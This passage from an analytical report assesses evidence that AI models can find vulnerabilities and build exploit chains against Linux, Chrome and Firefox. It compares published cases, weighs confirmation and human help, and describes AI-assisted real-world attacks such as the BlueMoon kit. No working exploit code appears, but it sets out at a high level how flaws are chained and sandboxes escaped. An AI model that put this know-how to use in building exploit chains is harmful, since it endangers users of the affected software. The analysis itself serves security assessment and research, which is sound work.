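The one-hour figure is of limited use because it covers only the search that found Copy Fail, not any searches that found nothing. The flaw also belongs to the same class as Dirty Pipe, a well-known Linux vulnerability from 2022, so anyone looking for it had a public example of this kind of mistake. According to daily.dev, another member of the class, Dirty Frag, followed on 7 May. Its exploit combines two flaws because each works on some Linux configurations where the other fails. The combination makes the attack work on more machines, but unlike the second and third flaws in XBOW's Chrome chain, it does not cross an additional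 boundary.

The exploit from STAR Labs, a security research company, took much more work to complete. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* reports that STAR Labs researcher Lee Jia Jie used AI to help find CVE-2026-53264 and to speed up the exploit's development. The flaw is a use-after-free that depends on a race between two operations, like the one Heelan found with o3. Lee's exploit gives root access on CentOS Stream 9 if the kernel has particular settings.

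Besides winning the race, Lee used return-oriented programming, which joins fragments of a program's existing code to do what the attacker wants. His exploit contains the positions of those fragments as fixed numbers. The positions can change between kernel versions, so an attacker targeting a different version would probably have to find new ones. The Copy Fail script needs no such changes for the four distributions on Bugcrowd's list.

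Knowing that AI helped find a flaw is not enough to tell how hard the flaw was to exploit, which makes OpenAI's 948 exploits difficult to interpret. If most of them resemble Copy Fail, the pipeline's main achievement was finding and confirming flaws. If many resemble the STAR Labs flaw, the pipeline also automated difficult exploit development hundreds of times. The ten new techniques are some evidence of difficult work, but they do not show how common it was. A breakdown of the cost by type of flaw would be much more informative than the average.

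### An account first, and no browser

All 948 exploits require an attacker to already have access to the machine. Getting that access may be the harder part on a home computer with one user, but many people already have an ordinary account on a shared server. Bugcrowd considered the risk from Copy Fail highest for systems where several customers share one kernel, machines that automatically build and test other people's software, and services that run code written by AI.

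OpenAI believes a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a machine that lacks the latest patches should be treated as having root. It recommends tools such as Firecracker and gVisor, which isolate programs from the machine's main kernel. This makes flaws in that kernel harder to reach and limits the damage from a successful attack.

OpenAI has not combined any of these exploits with an attack on a browser. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and these could be a starting point for such an attack. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says the model produced evidence and reproducible tests for them. An attacker would still have to turn one of them into a working exploit and combine it with a kernel flaw that can be reached from inside the process sandbox. Some of the 948 kernel flaws probably can't be reached from there, and it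 is unclear how many can.

### Who else had found the flaws

When OpenAI finished its analysis, Linux's developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel. Another 43 had patches waiting, and 299 were being publicly reported and discussed. International Business Times reports 588 previously unknown flaws. That equals 948 minus the 61 and the 299, so "previously unknown" probably means that nobody had fixed or publicly reported the flaw by that time.

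If so, other people had found about 360 of the flaws, or 38%, at around the same time. This is the best outside support for OpenAI's results, because these people had no reason to make its model look good. But it only supports the claim that the flaws exist, not that the exploits work. Bot Mutiny points out that every figure comes from OpenAI's own tests, and no outsider has confirmed that there are 948 working exploits. The overlap is also concerning because attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws.

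OpenAI had written patches for the flaws, but Linux's developers still had to review and accept them. Some headlines nonetheless said that OpenAI had "patched" the flaws. OpenAI's researchers check each exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything, and at the developers' suggestion they started with the most serious flaws. International Business Times reports that they had sent 304 critical findings with proposed patches. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

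Most of the 948 exploits relied on flaws that had no fix when OpenAI finished, so keeping a machine up to date could not protect it from them. Some of the flaws may never have reached ordinary users because, according to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI tested a development version of the kernel from mid-October. With so many flaws still unfixed on 4 November, OpenAI had a good reason to publish totals and general descriptions without the exploits.

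## What the cases show about exploitation and chaining, compared

Each of OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits crosses one boundary, while XBOW's single Chrome attack crosses every boundary between a web page and the machine. The two results therefore cannot be ranked by number of exploits. The table compares all seven cases by where the system started, what it produced, which defences were on, what people did and who checked the result.

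| Case | Starting point | Best result | Defences on | What people did | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024–2026 | Source code, often with a recent fix | Crashes, no published exploit | None tested | Chose targets, reviewed reports | SQLite's developers, Apple, Google |
| o3 and ksmbd, 2025 | Selected source code | A correct written report | None tested | Chose the code, read the reports | ksmbd's maintainer |
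| Claude models and Firefox, 2026 | Crashes already found | Code execution in 2 (Opus 4.6) and 181 (Mythos Preview) of 250 attempts | Some, but no process sandbox | Built the test | Mozilla for the flaws, Anthropic for the exploits |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym, 2026 | Known flaws | Code execution on 21 of 41 flaws (six attempts each) and 157 of 898 (one attempt each) | V8 sandbox on in the first, main defences off in the second | Built the tests | University researchers |
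| XBOW, August 2026 | Chrome Beta | Full chain | Both of Chrome's sandboxes | Chose targets, redirected agents, joined the parts | Google |
| Anthropic, April and October 2026 | Real software and a prompt | Browser chains, local and remote root | Standard, though some targets lacked key ones | Disputed | Vendors for the flaws, Anthropic for the exploits |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Linux source code | Root from a user account through 948 flaws | Those of a stock desktop | Built the pipeline, reviewed results | OpenAI, with outside reports of some flaws |

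No row shows a full chain that a model built with little human help and an outsider confirmed. XBOW's chain has the best confirmation, but XBOW's researchers were heavily involved. Anthropic's October attacks needed much less help, according to the company, whose account is the only evidence of how the model worked. The conclusion that a model can build full chains alone therefore combines the confirmation from one case with the independence reported in the other. This inference is reasonable because the cases are only months apart, but a single case with both would be stronger evidence.

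The two earliest cases provide no measurement of exploitation, because nobody publicly tested those flaws against a defence. They are evidence about exploitation only to the extent that the ability to find flaws correlates with the ability to exploit them.

### How far a found flaw should move belief

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 AI systems can build a full chain, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being able to. All 1,000 search the same browser, and 95 of the 100 chain-capable systems find a serious flaw, as do 450 of the other 900. Of the 545 systems that found a flaw, 95 can build a full chain, or about 17%.

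The chance rises so little because half of the incapable systems find a flaw too. If only 5% of them did, the same discovery would raise the chance from 10% to 68%, but if 90% did, the chance would stay below 11%.

Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox but rarely managed to exploit one. This is the best evidence against the theory that a system able to find a new memory flaw in well-tested code must understand such flaws well enough to exploit them. In 2024 someone could have used that theory to defend a low figure. Finding a flaw should now count as weaker evidence of exploit capability than it did then.

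Further discoveries by the same system add even less evidence of capability, because they are not independent tests. A system that searches well but cannot exploit anything will also find ten flaws. In the first example, one discovery multiplies the odds of capability by 1.9. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 for each of ten flaws would wrongly give a probability of nearly 99% that the system could build a chain.

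A working exploit is much better evidence that a system can build a full chain. Suppose one system in ten is chain-capable, and that 60% of those systems and 5% of the others can turn a flaw into code execution with the sandboxes off. A system that does so then has a 57% chance of being chain-capable. With the V8 sandbox on, the shares might be 50% and 1%, which would raise the chance to 85%. Some doubt remains because the exploit has not escaped the process sandbox. A full chain removes that doubt, leaving only the questions of whether the chain really worked and how much of the skill came from people.

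The lack of a public exploit can be almost worthless or quite strong evidence that a system can't build a full chain, depending on how likely a capable system's exploit is to be made public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are capable, and their owners publish an exploit only 5% of the time. Then 95 capable systems and all 900 incapable ones will have no public exploit, so the lack of one lowers the chance that a system is capable only from 10% to 9.5%. Google's silence about exploits for Big Sleep's Chrome flaws is evidence of roughly this strength. If testers instead asked every system for a full chain and published every result, and capable systems succeeded 80% of the time, a failure would lower the chance from 10% to about 2%.

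OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no full chain. That result is the stronger kind of evidence, but only about the model working alone. XBOW's researchers built a chain with the same model.

In its April announcement, Anthropic reported nearly a dozen Linux kernel exploits from Mythos Preview that gave an ordinary user root access. The model failed only at exploiting the kernel over the network. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* wrongly says that it found several possible exploits in the kernel but could not exploit any of them.

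### Why many flaws make a chain easier

One discovery is weak evidence of chaining ability, but a large stock of flaws makes chaining easier, as Anthropic's Chrome flaws illustrated. It helps even more when a chain has three stages. Suppose again, for illustration, that each flaw has a 10% chance of becoming a usable exploit. With one candidate per stage, the chance of completing all three stages is one in a thousand. With 20 candidates per stage, the chance that all 20 fail at a given stage is about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). Each stage then has an 88% chance of success, and all three succeed about 68% of the time.

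This calculation treats every attempt as independent, but exploits for flaws at the same stage often have to get past the same defence. Suppose the model has a 50% chance at each stage of being able to bypass the defence. If it can, each flaw there has a 20% chance of becoming an exploit, and if it can't, none will. Each flaw still has a 10% chance on average, but a stage now succeeds only 49% of the time, and all three stages succeed 12% of the time.

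ExploitBench gives some support to this gloomier version. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the V8 sandbox for 16 flaws and outside it for none. If each of the 16 had given it an independent 10% chance of escaping the sandbox, it would have had about an 81% chance of escaping at least once. A shared barrier is a more natural explanation, and a model facing one would gain very little from more flaws of the same kind.

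The finished stages also have to fit together, because each exploit gives the attacker a particular ability in a particular process and the next one has to be able to start from there. In XBOW's chain, the second stage provided a single write outside the V8 sandbox, and the third had to work with that. If an attacker had one finished exploit for each stage, and each of the two links between stages had an even chance of working, the 68% would fall to 17%. Spare exploits would raise it by providing more combinations to try.

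CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports on Project Glasswing, which let organisations that defend critical software use Anthropic's Mythos models. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high.

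These flaws are spread across many organisations' products, and a chain can use only those in its target. For a single target, the nearest published equivalent to 20 candidates per stage is Anthropic's set of Chrome flaws, which Kumari puts at 21 for the renderer and 13 for escaping the sandbox. Repairs shrink such a set slowly. About a month into Glasswing, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source projects and that developers had fixed 75 of them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

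### Which results reach the public

Coverage of Anthropic's five October attacks omits how many other targets the model failed on, so readers cannot tell how often it succeeds. Suppose one company tries its model on 50 targets, with a 10% chance of a working attack on each, and gets about five successes, as expected. Another company tries six targets and succeeds on five. The second company's model is far better, but both companies could publish five impressive attacks.

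Bruce Schneier and David Lie make a similar complaint about the April results in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, where they argue that the public had seen a "highlight reel" without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic had published one check, in which contractors reviewed 198 findings by hand and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026).

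In a larger check in May, independent security firms assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, the Indian Express reports. They judged 90.6% of them to be real, but confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62.4%. The 90.6% figure largely answers the complaint about false alarms. The lower figure suggests that the first sample overstated how accurately the model rates severity, although the two reviews may not have measured severity in the same way. Neither figure gives the share of flaws that anyone could exploit.

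Other findings are missing because nobody has checked them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had "several hundred crashes" that he hadn't had time to validate and was deliberately withholding from the Linux kernel's maintainers. Until someone checks these crashes, they are not evidence for or against the model. The maintainers are a useful outside source on discovery because they gain nothing from making a model look good. One of them, Willy Tarreau, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

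Researchers outside the AI companies also have reasons to prefer positive results. *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a practitioner's account of testing models on real software, gives "too much pressure to achieve an affirmative result" as one reason to distrust academic work in this area.

Even a published success rate may be the best of several tries. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, ExploitBench co-author Brumley says that Mythos Preview can exploit an already fixed Chrome flaw "about 50% of the time". That matches the 21 of 41 flaws that Cheng and colleagues count as exploited over six attempts per flaw. The figure would be useful to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of Chrome but would mislead one who has only one chance.

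Reports also disagree about how much people contributed. Infosecurity Magazine describes ExploitBench's nudges as occasional human hints, although the harness sent them automatically. Some coverage of XBOW made the opposite mistake and left the researchers out. Expert help can be hard to see even in a complete log of what people typed. For example, someone watching 20 agents might notice that one has found something useful and stop the others, which is an important choice made without writing any code.

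The companies with the best results also sell the models. Tom's Hardware argues that restricting Mythos Preview helped Anthropic advertise it. But Anthropic had published a result a month earlier in which Opus 4.6 nearly always failed, and its April announcement included failed attacks. Disclosing these failures makes its successes more believable, but does not replace an outside check. The Hacker News found that the public record does not say who discovered the Windows flaw in the October announcement, so even Anthropic's credit for the discovery depends on its own statement.

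Headlines can exaggerate further, as when The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's whole project took 30 hours. The agents spent 30 hours triggering the suspected flaws, while the scan and manual analysis took ten days.

### Looking for AI-built chains in real attacks

Attacks on real victims could provide evidence that does not depend on what AI companies choose to publish. The closest case so far is BlueMoon, an exploit kit that at least four espionage groups used against Chrome on Windows. Proofpoint, the security company that named the kit, describes the attacks in *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026).

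IlSoftware.it's *BlueMoon* explains that BlueMoon combined three flaws, none of which would have been enough alone. One gave the attacker control of memory in V8, another allowed an escape from the V8 sandbox, and a third raised the attacker's privileges on Windows. The official description of CVE-2026-87491, the September flaw used for the V8 sandbox escape, mentions only code execution inside a sandbox, but in BlueMoon it was the middle step of a full chain.

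There are signs that AI agents helped write the kit. Xakep's *Сразу четыре хак-группы пользуются эксплоит-китом BlueMoon* (2026) lists detailed diagnostic logs, comments about successive rounds of debugging, and a reference to a file for passing context from one session to the next. The last is the most suggestive, because people often keep such files for coding agents, which may not remember earlier sessions. But a developer could have used an agent only to debug a chain that people had designed. IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) says the AI evidence "stops short of a claim", and SC Media's *Chinese state-linked hackers exploit Chrome vulnerability* says only that AI may have helped.

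The kit's developer also may not have had to find the V8 flaws. Proofpoint says in TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* that the developer probably worked from Chromium's public fixes. The fix for the first V8 flaw appeared in the source code on 7 August, Proofpoint saw the first attacks on 28 August, and the fix reached ordinary Chrome users on 3 September. If AI sped up the work, it probably helped most with turning a fix into an exploit, as Mythos Preview had done for 8 of 18 Firefox patches in Anthropic's test.

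In November 2026, Google reported a clearer case of this ability. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework designed to generate exploits from security patches. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a framework had turned flaws into exploits without human help in real attacks. This is evidence about exploiting known flaws, not finding new ones.

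Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* reports that in May Google had "high confidence" that an attacker had used a model to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid login. The flaw was a faulty rule rather than a memory error. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* says that attackers used the exploit in the wild. However, Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google and the developer disclosed the flaw before the planned mass attack.

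There is therefore some evidence that AI helped with a real browser chain, but no public evidence of a real attack in which AI built a browser or kernel chain mostly alone. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. In May, investigators noticed AI's role because the exploit contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, which a more careful attacker would have deleted.

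### What a demonstration leaves out

An exploit has to be reliable because an attacker may get only one attempt, and reliability falls as a chain gets longer. If three independent stages each work 90% of the time, the whole chain works 73% of the time. At 80% each, it works about half the time. Few of the published AI results include a success rate for the finished exploit on its first run, and that rate can't be calculated from a count of exploits such as OpenAI's 948.

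An attacker may also need the exploit to work on many versions of a system. BlueMoon's Windows stage worked on fewer versions than its Chrome stage, so the kit checked the version before running the Windows stage. Moving an exploit to another operating system can also take new work. Calif demonstrated its five-flaw Chrome chain on Windows, but used a new technique to attack the graphics process on Linux, where it found the defences harder to defeat. Anthropic demonstrated its October Chrome chain on macOS and XBOW demonstrated its chain on Windows, so neither result shows that the same chain would work on the other system.

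Anthropic acknowledges in its work on turning patches into exploits that finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources. Delivery can require another flaw. Hacktron's attack on Discord opened the Calculator, but a real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to get the exploit to a victim.

Stealth matters less when an exploit will soon stop working. The groups that used BlueMoon made little effort to hide, and TechRadar reports Proofpoint's theory that they were hurrying to use it before the fixes reached users. An attacker running a long spying operation would need to stay hidden, and an experiment that ends by opening the Calculator does not test that ability.

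The largest gap in the seven cases is remote attacks on phones. Anthropic's Android attack requires physical access to the phone. Its Safari attack may have worked on iPhones, since Apple fixed the central flaw in the iPhone's software, but it gave access to browser data, not the device. None of the cases includes a result comparable to ForcedEntry, a much harder attack that began with a crafted iMessage and ended in control of the whole phone.

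### What exploit developers think

One security firm also used ForcedEntry to explain its scepticism about AI hackers. When GPT-5 was current, Pedhapati and sudi wrote in *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet* that AI agents could find many of the attack's individual flaws but would have no idea where to start if told to hack iMessage. Building such a chain took people months, and the models of the time could hardly work for hours. They called the "drop-in AI hacker" a marketing lie.

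In July 2026, Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Ultra setting, developed a complete renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome with "limited nudges". Three months earlier, a researcher at the firm had spent about 20 hours getting a Claude model out of dead ends. The newer model delegated work to other agents and checked its assumptions. The post concludes that exploit development as people know it is dead for anyone who can afford enough computing power.

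Hacktron has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells AI security tools and works with OpenAI. But the comparison with its earlier experiment is informative, and the firm had published its doubts when models did badly. The task resembled ExploitBench, so the result is about exploitation inside the renderer. It does not show whether the model could have found every flaw in a chain and escaped the process sandbox.

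A sceptical exploit developer made almost exactly that distinction in the comments on Calif's blog. The commenter uses AI to look for variants of known flaws, maintain exploits and study compiled programs, but said the claim that AI would soon consistently produce full iOS or Chrome chains with no human researcher involved felt like "snake oil". The reply warned against taking a lack of evidence for that capability as evidence that it doesn't exist.

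Calif's work on Ladybird, a newer browser with fewer defences, helps explain why experts can watch the same models and disagree. A Claude model took the attack from a flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine to running system commands in hours, when Calif would have expected it to take months. Calif says the missing defences are half the reason the work went so quickly. It also says that any one of three defences in Safari would have stopped the same chain, and that Chrome has equivalents. Someone who had seen only the Ladybird result could easily have overestimated what the model would do to Chrome.

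The October attack on Chrome directly challenges the sceptics, because Anthropic says its model got through those defences with little help. Even if every detail were right, the attack would not settle the commenter's objection, since one exploit chain does not show that a model can produce them consistently. To show consistency, a developer would have to choose several current targets in advance and publish the failures along with the successes.
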